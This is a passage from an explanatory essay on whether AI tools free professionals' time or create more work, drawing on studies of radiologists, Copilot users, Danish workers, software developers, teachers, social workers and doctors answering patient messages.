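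| Average pay | about $350,000 (2015) | $571,000 (2025) |

The first two rows come from Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, and the third comes from the American College of Radiology (ACR). The pay figures come from Quiroz-Gutierrez and Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an essay by the researcher Deena Mousa. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so pay rose by about a fifth after inflation.

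Job advertisements also suggest a shortage. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a recruiting platform that counted 7,469 openings in May 2026, nearly one for every five radiologists. Many of these probably reflect people changing jobs. The 1,470 openings unfilled for more than 60 days, equal to about 4% of the workforce, are a better sign of unmet demand.

Hospitals did not follow Hinton's advice. Radiology Business reports that the number of training places rose by about 33% between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449. According to RT Medical, a radiology technology company, the 2026 round offered nearly 5% more places than the year before, although fewer doctors applied. Fear of AI may have put some of them off, a worry one radiologist raised with Quiroz-Gutierrez, but a single year's decline is weak evidence that it did.

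Hospitals can't quickly train enough radiologists to end the shortage. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that adding many more trainees would require more federal funding. More radiologists are also leaving, which has offset the training places already added. If 2.5% leave each year instead of 1.1%, the country loses about 540 more a year, while the places added since 2010 bring in only about 360. Some of today's vacancies would therefore exist even if imaging had not grown.

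The ACR's research institute projects that by 2055 the number of radiologists will grow by 20.9% and imaging by 17% to 25%, depending on the type of scan, which would leave the shortage about the same. But if Northwestern's 15.5% time saving extended to every kind of scan and demand for imaging did not rise in response, it would affect the shortage more than the difference between those growth rates. Long-range forecasts of a shortage are therefore no more reliable than their assumptions about AI.

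Britain's shortage of radiologists has not reliably produced jobs for them. The country has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 12.8, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census* reports that the workforce grew by 4.7% in 2024 while demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8%. Yet 36% of radiology departments had a freeze on hiring radiologists in 2025, up from 19% the year before, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR releases latest data on workforce*.

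Nearly a million scan results in England took longer than a month, despite heavy NHS spending on short-term measures to cover the shortage of radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years* reports that these measures cost £362 million in 2025, including £241 million paid to private companies whose radiologists read scans remotely. If AI saved time in these departments, managers might first cancel some of their contracts with these companies, which would reduce demand for radiologists without cutting any hospital's own staff.

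### How many scans each radiologist reads

If AI had greatly increased how much radiologists can do, each of them should now read more scans. The best-known figures come from a study of 46 million examinations at about 170 US practice sites, by radiologist Matthew Davenport and co-authors in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports that the average radiologist read 49.1 examinations per working day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024, a rise of 0.6%.

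That figure may understate the gain, because it is too small to account for the study's rise of about 31% in examinations. The number of radiologists rose by nearly 24%, and each worked almost 5% fewer days on average. Multiplying the changes in staff, days and daily reading gives only 18% or 19% more examinations. To reach 31%, the sites must have handled about 11% more per day worked. One likely explanation is that the average counts every radiologist equally, while the ones who sped up also worked more days.

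Individual workloads changed far more than the average did. One quarter of radiologists went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9, and another quarter fell from nearly 79 to 54. The study seems to have grouped radiologists by how much their workload changed, since the supposedly less busy group started with the higher number, so some of the contrast was inevitable. Still, the first group now reads about 17 more scans a day, an increase that the stable average doesn't show.

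Examination counts also don't reflect how demanding each examination is. AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* describes a study in which the number of CT and MRI scans per hospital admission rose by about 20% between 2012 and 2023, while X-rays and ultrasounds became less common. An X-ray report takes roughly three minutes and a chest CT report seven, so replacing five X-rays a day with five chest CTs adds about 20 minutes of work without changing the count. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) reports that the on-call workload at a Dutch hospital, measured in relative value units (RVUs), quadrupled between 2006 and 2020 because of growth in CT. The flat average is evidence against a large jump in speed, but radiologists may be doing more work than it suggests.

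### Is this a Jevons paradox?

In an essay, Mousa makes the popular argument that radiology fits the Jevons paradox so far: "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become." The machines have improved and radiologists have become busier, but AI could have caused the growth in scanning this way only if it had first made scans cheaper, faster or easier to get.

AI could have caused only a small part of the growth up to early 2024. Even if AI had produced the whole 11% gain per day worked, and every freed hour had attracted new scans, it would account for about a third of the 31% rise. That much is unlikely, because AI was not used widely enough. Only around 30% of US radiologists used AI in routine work even in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a news site of the City University of New York's journalism school. One of them, Andrew Moriarity, said AI adds to the job because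 every output needs checking.

Waiting times also grew longer. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that the time taken to return Medicare patients' results rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024, and that most of the increase came in the last few years. AI may have kept the delays from growing even longer, but it did not cause a rebound in demand by returning results faster and so making scans more attractive to the doctors who order them.

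Prices fell because of Medicare's budget rules, not AI. ACR found that Medicare paid radiologists 29.1% less per patient in 2021 than in 2005, after inflation, although each patient received 13% more services. That is about 37% less per service. Medicare has to keep its total spending on doctors within a budget, so it cuts the payment for each service when the number of services grows. More scanning therefore lowered the price, which is the reverse of a Jevons paradox, where a lower price leads to more use.

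Aging is the most common alternative explanation, but the population ages too slowly to add much to the average number of scans per person. Issue Number One cites an official estimate that older Americans have scans at least twice as often as everyone else. If people over 65 have twice as many scans and their share of the population rises from 16% to 18%, roughly the change between 2018 and 2024, the average rises by less than 2%. If they have three times as many, it rises by 3%.

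Most of the growth must therefore come from something else, most likely changes in how doctors order scans. An emergency doctor who has no time for a full examination can order a scan instead, and the scan protects that doctor if the patient later sues. The ordering doctor benefits while a radiologist does the extra work, so overload in one job adds to overload in the other. None of the sources measures how much of the growth comes from fear of lawsuits and how much from scans that help more patients than before.

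Some of the 31% may also be due to which practices took part. Their number of radiologists grew by nearly 24% in six years, compared with 17.3% nationally over the nine years to 2023, according to ACR. Large practices have been absorbing small ones, so sites in the study may have gained both scans and staff from practices outside it.

The demand for radiologists grew because doctors ordered more scans and each scan still needed a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and limited training places mean few new radiologists are available. More scans have therefore led to vacancies and higher pay, as employers compete for existing radiologists. Neither the physician requirement nor the shortage of training places explains why doctors order more scans.

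Most of the evidence for this predates the spread of AI-drafted reports, so a real rebound could have begun since. The signs would be more scans read per radiologist and shorter waits, followed by faster growth in orders.

### From film to digital images

Radiology has an earlier and better example of rebound. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with images on a screen, so radiologists no longer had to wait for someone to develop, find and deliver the film. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the change.

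After departments went digital, the median wait for an X-ray report also fell, from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who had gone home and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to the hospital. A report that takes three days is of little use for urgent decisions, so faster results made scans worth ordering in more cases. Doctors had once reserved whole-body CT for exceptional accident victims, but it became a common choice.

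Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Patients did not see doctors correspondingly more often, but each visit led to more imaging. Whether this was a full Jevons paradox depends on which productivity figure applies:

| Productivity gain | Change in scans | Change in radiologists' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, as for X-rays in Vancouver | +60% | +26% |
| 98%, as for CT in Vancouver | +60% | −19% |

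The true figure probably lies between these, because radiologists read both kinds of scan. The calculation also applies one Canadian hospital's productivity to all American patients.

Digital images cannot have caused all of the growth. If halving the wait had by itself raised scanning by 60%, the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting would be about −0.7, several times the English estimates for surgery. Doctors may respond more strongly to a fast report than patients do to a shorter surgical list, but scanners also became faster and more capable over the same years. Still, unlike in the AI case, productivity rose a great deal and waits fell, and both changes gave doctors a reason to order more scans.

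### How much of the job is reading

Radiologists might keep their jobs even if the number of scans stopped growing, because they do more than interpret images. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time on this. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors, taught trainees and performed procedures.

One reader of Mousa's essay objected that the figure is too low for a typical radiologist. The study counted meals and personal time as part of the working day, and much of the remaining time went to teaching and image-guided procedures, which many radiologists do not do. Another, commenting on a reprint, pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and read all day. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that 73% of US radiologists do at least some remote reading. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who co-founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez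 about reading 150 to 200 scans in a night shift, which leaves little time for anything else.

The disagreement makes a large difference to how much time AI could free in an eight-hour day:

| Share of the day spent reading and reporting | If AI saves 15.5% of that time | If AI saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 27 minutes | 86 minutes |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 216 minutes |

A hospital radiologist with 27 spare minutes could easily spend them answering colleagues' questions. A radiologist working from home with more than three and a half spare hours has no other duties, so they read more scans as long as the queue is full. If they are paid per scan, they may also earn more.

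English hospitals already buy remote reading from outside companies, which also shows that reading is easier to separate from the rest of the job than the 36% figure implies. In the terms used earlier, hospital radiologists have a strong bundle of tasks and remote readers have a weak one, so a national average for the profession could hide a fall in demand for remote readers. The objectors are right about those readers, but the 36% figure is still a useful warning against treating the whole specialty as image recognition.

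### Findings that lead to more scans

AI can also create imaging work by detecting more. An *incidental finding* is something unexpected on a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason. For example, a CT scan for stomach pain might show a small lung nodule at the edge of the image. The nodule is probably harmless, but the radiologist can't be sure and recommends another scan in several months to see whether it has grown, and that scan may show something else.

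If 10% of scans, including follow-ups, lead to another scan, 1,000 original scans become about 1,111. If AI points out more small abnormalities and raises the share to 15%, the total becomes about 1,176, or 6% more. If the same software saves 15.5% of the time per scan, the extra follow-ups reduce the overall saving to about 11%. They would eliminate the saving if the share reached 24%. These rates are invented, and the real ones vary with the kind of scan and the patient's age.

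The extra scans come from what the AI detects and would happen even if it saved no time, so strictly speaking they are not rebound. Better software could also reduce follow-ups by recognizing that a spot is harmless. Which effect is larger depends partly on developers' goals. Prashant Warier, founder of the imaging company Qure.ai, told Issue Number One that its products are more about early diagnosis than about reducing workload. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future*, a review of imaging research, judged that more than 86% of the AI studies it examined would add to radiologists' work, mostly because processing and interpreting the images would take longer. The review predates current drafting tools, which are designed to save time.

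Older mammogram software shows how flagging suspicious areas can create work without helping patients. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. The Swedish and German results are much better, with more cancers found and few or no extra false alarms. But screening looks for one disease, and the software's suggestions are easy to check against later diagnoses. A general CT scan can show hundreds of minor abnormalities, and it may take years to learn which were worth following up.

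### Reading without a radiologist

A few medical imaging systems already work without a doctor. IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and US regulators allow it to give results without a physician checking them. According to Mousa, this permission covers only adults not previously diagnosed with the condition, the photographs must meet set standards, and the software must refuse poor images and refer the patient to a specialist. Radiologists do not usually read eye photographs, so IDx-DR provides little evidence about their jobs.

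US regulators require more evidence for software that replaces a doctor than for software that assists one. A company selling assistive software can show that it performs as well as products already on the market. To sell software that reads scans on its own, the company must also prove that the software will detect and reject scans it cannot handle. Hospitals also need someone to pay if the software is wrong. Some malpractice insurers cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and the maker of IDx-DR had to offer clinics its own liability protection.

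For simple scans, these rules may now matter more than the technology. Mousa argued that most radiology software detects a single finding, so a hospital would need dozens of programs to replace one radiologist. That is less true of newer systems such as Northwestern's, which drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. An employer would still gain little from fully automating the easiest readings if AI has already made them very fast. In Singapore, removing the radiologist from the reading of a normal chest X-ray would save another 12 seconds, but the hospital would take on the legal risk of every error.

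Among women screened with AI in Germany, software tagged 59% of mammograms as normal, but those took only about 46% of the reading time. If nobody read those mammograms, the average reading time for the rest would be 67 seconds instead of 50. A manager who kept the old daily quota would be asking the remaining radiologists for a third more work, all of it on the harder cases.

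## Saved time in offices, software teams, schools and social work

Most people who use AI at work do not treat patients, so their employers can't count visits or scans to see how workers use the time it saves. An office worker who finishes an email early can start another task or take a break. To find out what workers do, researchers have analyzed software logs and payroll records and spent months watching people work.

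### An experiment with email, documents and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that summarizes email threads, drafts text and takes notes on meetings. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They relied on the software's logs instead of asking workers how much time they had saved.

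| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of being offered Copilot | Effect of using it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours | −18 minutes | −50 minutes |
| Email threads answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in video meetings | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

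Regular users are those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, and many workers did not. The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that people who used it less often saved no time. If they saved a little, the true figure for regular users is lower.

The logs may also overstate the saving because they count emails opened less than 15 minutes apart as one continuous session. Someone who glances at a message every ten minutes therefore appears to spend the whole morning on email. Copilot users did their email in fewer sessions, which would lower the measured time even if they read and wrote no faster than before.

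Still, workers answered about as many email threads in less time, so they did not simply spend the saved time on more email. Nearly a quarter of the saving came outside working hours. During the working day, regular users gained about four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. The logs do not show how workers used those blocks. Workers did not clearly finish more documents or spend longer in meetings, but they could have been thinking, phoning customers or working in other programs.

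People used Copilot most in meetings, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. A simple explanation is that nobody can shorten a meeting alone, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests instead that workers might be moving more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings because AI had made them more useful, but it found little change in the kinds of meetings people attended.

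### Danish payroll records

Email logs cannot measure total working hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combined a survey of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could easily affect, including teaching, accounting, software development and office work.

Among chatbot users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other job tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some people gave more than one answer, and the answers don't show how many minutes went to each use.

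Payroll records show that little of the saved time became shorter paid hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect on hours or earnings of more than 2%. That is 48 minutes of a 40-hour week, so there could have been a smaller reduction. But they found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour a day is more than 12% of a 40-hour week, so an equal cut in paid hours would have been hard to miss. People could still have cut back on unpaid evening work, which payroll records are unlikely to include.

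Employers did not cut jobs either. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff, including those early in their careers, at about the same rate as other workplaces. The number of young workers in the exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

Some of the saved time went into work that AI had created. About 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers encouraged their use, bought them or trained staff, compared with 8% where employers did nothing to promote them. Of the new tasks that directly involved AI, 35% were checking its output or making sure people used it properly, and another 26% were fitting it into the way the workplace ran. This second kind of work may fade once the tools are familiar.

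Humlum and Vestergaard updated their paper in March 2026, but the records still end in December 2024. They cover the period when most people used AI to answer questions and draft text, before software agents that work for hours on their own became common.

### Eight months inside one company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed work there two days a week, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day.

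Product managers and designers began to write code, and people attempted tasks that they would once have outsourced or put off. Engineers then had to coach their colleagues and correct their code, often in quick conversations that didn't appear in any project plan. People sent prompts during lunch or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. As everyone got faster, they came to expect more speed from each other.

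A study of one company can show that this happens and how one step leads to the next. It can also record details that logs and payrolls leave out, such as a prompt sent during lunch. It cannot show how common the pattern is or how many hours AI added. Ranganathan and Ye had no similar company without AI for comparison, and a growing technology firm might have become busier anyway. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that the two had not started with a hypothesis about whether AI adds work, which makes it less likely that they saw only what they expected.

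Participants in the Copilot experiment did less email in the evening, which seems to point the other way, but both results could be right. A worker could answer fewer emails after dinner but send more prompts, and the experiment's email measure would show only the drop in email. The tools also differed. In 2023 and 2024, Copilot mostly helped workers with tasks they were already doing, whereas by 2025 a designer could use AI to start an engineer's task.

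Ranganathan and Ye also report that workers took on tasks that might once have justified hiring someone. If so, saved time can reduce employment without layoffs or unfilled vacancies, because employers never advertise the jobs.

### Faster coding, slower checking

Software teams keep unusually good records of who did what. A developer proposes a change to a program by submitting a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the change becomes part of the product. If AI speeds up writing code but not reviewing it, more pull requests should pile up waiting for review.

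*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it AI caused.

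The developers did not use the saved time to work less. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These figures may overstate the extra work, since someone who submits twice as many changes shows up as active on more days, but they give no sign of shorter hours.

The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers also did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes grew faster than other changes. Some may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time to fix. Others may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, which would make them extra work created by using AI. He and colleagues lacked the records to tell old faults from new ones.

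The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. That is about twice as many per reviewer. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 changes that the company used to handle, the figures work out roughly like this:

| Type of review | Before | April 2026 | Change per reviewer |
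|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | +11% |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 | +95% |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 | Not applicable |
| Total | 100 | 310 | +107% |

Reviewers therefore wrote comments on only slightly more changes each. They approved most of the additional ones without comment or left them to software, which by the end reviewed 84% of all changes. Because reviewers did less for each change, the service standard fell, and their hours probably rose much less than the number of changes. According to the queueing models, a worker with discretion should respond to a longer line in this way.

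The effect on software quality is less clear. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a program can become harder to maintain for years before anyone has to undo a change. Changes the company labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar changes by the same developer.

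The company is a favorable case for AI. It put no limit on spending, and by April 2026 its main coding tool cost $856 a month per developer. The company showed no sign of needing fewer people. Total code changes rose 3.1-fold and changes per developer rose 2.1-fold, so about 50% more people were submitting them. Some of these people were probably managers who had started coding again, so the increase does not measure hiring.

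Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the production line. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The gains from using every kind of AI coding tool shrank at each stage:

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
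| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (new versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Part of the difference may come from counting releases, since a release can contain two new features or twenty. If developers put more into each release, 30% understates the increase in finished software. But lines of code overstate it even more, because AI often writes longer code than a person would.

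Customer demand was also a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. Cheaper production therefore did not bring a rebound in use for these apps. The result may not apply to software that companies write for themselves, because staff often wait years for features they have requested.

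### Lesson planning

A school's timetable sets how many classes a teacher takes, so a teacher who saves time on planning cannot easily use it to teach more pupils. The teacher can instead improve lessons, do other school work or work a shorter day.

Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, report a trial with 259 science teachers at 68 English schools. They randomly chose half the schools to use ChatGPT when planning lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, and asked the others to avoid generative AI. In the second half of the ten-week trial, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week planning these lessons and the others spent 81.5, a saving of 25 minutes, or 31%.

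The teachers recorded the minutes themselves in weekly diaries, and those using ChatGPT may have expected to save time and rounded down. The estimate is therefore more reliable than one from a survey question about how much time AI saves, but less reliable than one from a log.

The lessons in the trial took up about five hours of teaching a week, so teachers saved about five minutes for each hour taught. At that rate, a teacher with a 20-hour timetable would save about 100 minutes a week. The rate might not hold, because older pupils need harder material that takes longer to check. It could also be higher, since teachers used ChatGPT for only about a third of the lessons in the trial and could have used it for more.

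A panel of science teachers who did not know how the materials had been made found no difference in quality between the two groups. But Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, explain that they received fewer materials than they had hoped, and that teachers chose which ones to send. The panel therefore compared each group's favorite lessons and could have missed a decline in the ordinary ones.

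Teachers said they typically used the saved time for other planning and teaching tasks or to reduce their workload, but the researchers did not measure how much went to each. Some spent it on lesson planning itself, for example by writing extra questions on a topic their pupils found difficult. A teacher who does this may plan for as long as before but give a better lesson. About 42% of those asked agreed that ChatGPT had helped them tailor their teaching to their pupils.

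In the newer Danish survey, many teachers who reported new tasks said they now had to detect homework written by AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot themselves, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. Like follow-up scans in radiology, this extra work is not a rebound, but it can take up the time that AI saves, and teachers who do not use AI get the extra work without saving any time.

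### Social workers' notes

Social workers in Britain have begun to draft their official records with tools much like doctors' AI scribes. Beam, which makes the popular tool Magic Notes, estimates that the tool could save the country's social workers 50 million hours a year, according to Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, said that AI could "almost halve" social workers' paperwork time, as quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*.

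The institute, an independent research body, investigated such claims in 2025. Its research covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and included 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar transcript, the researcher Oliver Bruff says that some social workers reported spending half as long on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Starmer's figure is therefore close to the best case that users described, which was itself a user's estimate.

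Some of the people interviewed said they could work roughly nine to five for the first time in years. One social worker spent the saved time on neglected work, sending children more messages and asking about their day at school as well as what the law required her to ask.

Before it bought Magic Notes, Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in Scotland, studied how its staff spent their time. Stephen Morgan, its head of social work, said in the same webinar that children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week and that administration took about a third of their time. The council could not afford more administrative staff without cutting social workers. In a pilot in its adult protection team, the tool saved "up to nine hours a week on average", according to staff reports and the council's data.

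That figure is probably too high for most staff. Someone with a 36-hour contract who works nine extra hours would spend about 15 hours on administration, so saving nine would eliminate 60% of it. The figure also equals the unpaid overtime in the children's teams, so if it is right, staff there could use the entire saving to get back to their contracted hours and spend no more time with families. Families might still get more attention, since social workers told both Morgan and the institute that they felt more present when they did not have to take notes.

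Checking the drafts uses up some of the time saved. Bruff heard of drafts that contained invented details. These can do lasting harm, because the record may affect a child's care and the child may ask to read it as an adult. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but disagree widely about how reliable they are. Someone who trusts the draft may sign it after a glance, while a colleague reads every line, which could explain some of the wide range in reported savings. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff must edit every note, and managers do an extra check. As in the software company, part of the work has moved from writers to reviewers.

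Managers also decide whether social workers keep the time. Morgan said that Dumfries and Galloway did not introduce the tool to cut costs, but that some other areas had used the freed time to give social workers more cases. Rising demand gives councils a reason to do this. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports that new demand for adult social care has grown by an average of 2% to 5% a year since 2017. Suppose a social worker handles 20 cases in 36 hours and a tool saves three of those hours. The manager could add nearly two cases without lengthening the week, but if demand grew by 5% a year, it would produce that many extra cases in less than two years.

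The councils' own evaluations contain little evidence about which of these things happened. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports the institute's finding that these evaluations focus on efficiency rather than on results for the people receiving care. Dumfries and Galloway planned to repeat its time study after a year of full use, which could show whether staff spend more hours with families. The study would also need to count caseloads, because a social worker who takes on more families can spend more hours with families in total while each family gets fewer.

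## When clients use AI to ask for more

AI also makes it much quicker for clients to write a lawsuit, a complaint or a message to a doctor, so requests can arrive faster even if the professional's own tools save no time.

Suppose a dismissed worker has a 20% chance of winning $10,000 without a lawyer, so her claim is worth $2,000 on average. She doesn't file because she values the effort of preparing it at $3,000. If AI reduces that effort to the equivalent of $500, she files. Her need already existed but was hidden, like most of the legal problems for which Americans never seek help. A colleague with only a 6% chance of winning the same amount has a claim worth $600, so he now files too. The tribunal has to read both claims before it can tell which is stronger.

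Extra requests from clients who use AI can fill a professional's capacity as quickly as a rebound would, though they are not a rebound because the time saved was the client's, not the professional's. For a doctor who can treat 10 patients a day, a rise in arrivals from 9.5 to 9.75 a day doubles the average delay from 2 days to 4.

### Electronic visits

Some of the best evidence on what happens when requests become easier to make predates chatbots. US clinics began letting patients send their doctors secure messages, or e-visits, hoping these would replace some office visits. *The Impact of e-Visits in Primary Care* (Bavafa, Hitt and Terwiesch, 2016) followed more than 140,000 patients of one large provider from 2008 to 2013. Messages were free, and patients started using them at different times. In a difference-in-differences comparison, patients who began messaging made 6% to 7% more office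 visits.

In a cruder comparison, Bavafa and colleagues looked only at patients who eventually used messages, and office visits seemed to fall by about 10%, as earlier studies had found. When they added patients who never used messages, the estimate changed to an increase. A third method, based on how much each doctor messaged other patients, gave a very imprecise estimate six times as large.

The published version, *The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health*, puts the increase at about 6% and reports that doctors accepted 15% fewer new patients each month. The percentage drop in new patients can be larger because they fill few of a doctor's appointments. Suppose a doctor has 300 appointments a month, 20 with new patients and 50 with patients who have started messaging. A 6% increase in those 50 adds three appointments. If the doctor adds no hours, these can replace three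 of the 20 new-patient appointments, a 15% drop. In the draft, Bavafa and colleagues found that doctors who took up messaging did not change the number or length of their appointments.

A message can lead to a visit because it mentions a symptom the doctor feels obliged to examine, or because the written answer leaves the patient unsure. The effects on health were mixed, so it is unclear whether the extra visits met needs that had gone unnoticed. Either way, the extra visits kept some people from joining the practice.

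### Patient messages and AI-drafted replies

Messaging has since become routine for patients. NYU Langone Health reports that its researchers studied more than 140 million US patient records and found that messages from patients rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. Phone calls fell by only 6%, and office visits returned to between two and three a year per patient.

The average patient wrote 0.99 messages in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. Among patients who wrote at all, the average rose from 2.2 to 5.4 a year, AJMC reports. Both averages rose by almost the same percentage, so nearly all of the growth came from more messages per sender. Messaging surged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started this growth. The study counted messages and did not test whether AI has added to them since.

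If a doctor with 1,500 patients answered all their messages, the increase would add about ten a day. At a minute and a half each, these would take 15 minutes, about as much time as AI scribes saved per eight hours of appointments at the five academic centers. In practice, nurses and other doctors answer some of the messages, but the comparison shows how easily extra messages could use up the time a scribe saves.

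Software can also draft the replies. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors in San Diego to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who got none. Reading time rose by 21.8%, because doctors had to read the draft as well as the message. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance, and replies grew 17.9% longer. Before the drafts, a typical message took about 26 seconds to read and 70 to answer, so doctors spent five or six more seconds reading and saved at most about four replying. Some doctors complained that the drafts recommended appointments too readily. If they sent such drafts unchanged, the software would create the kind of visits that Bavafa and colleagues found.

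Later studies mostly agree that the savings are small. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, from a Dutch hospital, clinicians who used a substantial part of the draft compared with those who started from a blank page as follows:

| Median time per message | Blank page | Draft used |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting to reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
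| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

The difference in total time could easily be chance. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, so the messages they answered with drafts may have differed from the others. A New York study of more than 55,000 messages found a clearer benefit. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used the drafts about 20% of the time and responded 7% faster, saving about 20 seconds per message, though the effort of reviewing drafts may offset that saving.

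A 2026 test of newer models was not much more encouraging. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with expert replies, using more than 146,000 primary care conversations. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context. The best models cut the expected editing by 25% or 26%, according to JUCM, but clinicians might still spend longer correcting a draft than writing their own reply. The researchers tested the text of the drafts and did not time clinicians at work.

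As with scribes, clinicians can feel relief without saving time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Stanford pilot in which reading and writing times did not change but scores for task load and exhaustion improved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also reports inconsistent time savings but a lighter perceived burden. Feeling less burdened does not give doctors more time to answer the additional messages.

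### Lawsuits without lawyers

Federal courts are a hard place to sue without a lawyer. The filing fee is $405, and the complaint has to set out a plausible case under the right law. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation:

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
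|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The rise has continued in 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 cases for the year as of May. That is a faster pace than in 2025, whether the count began in October or January.

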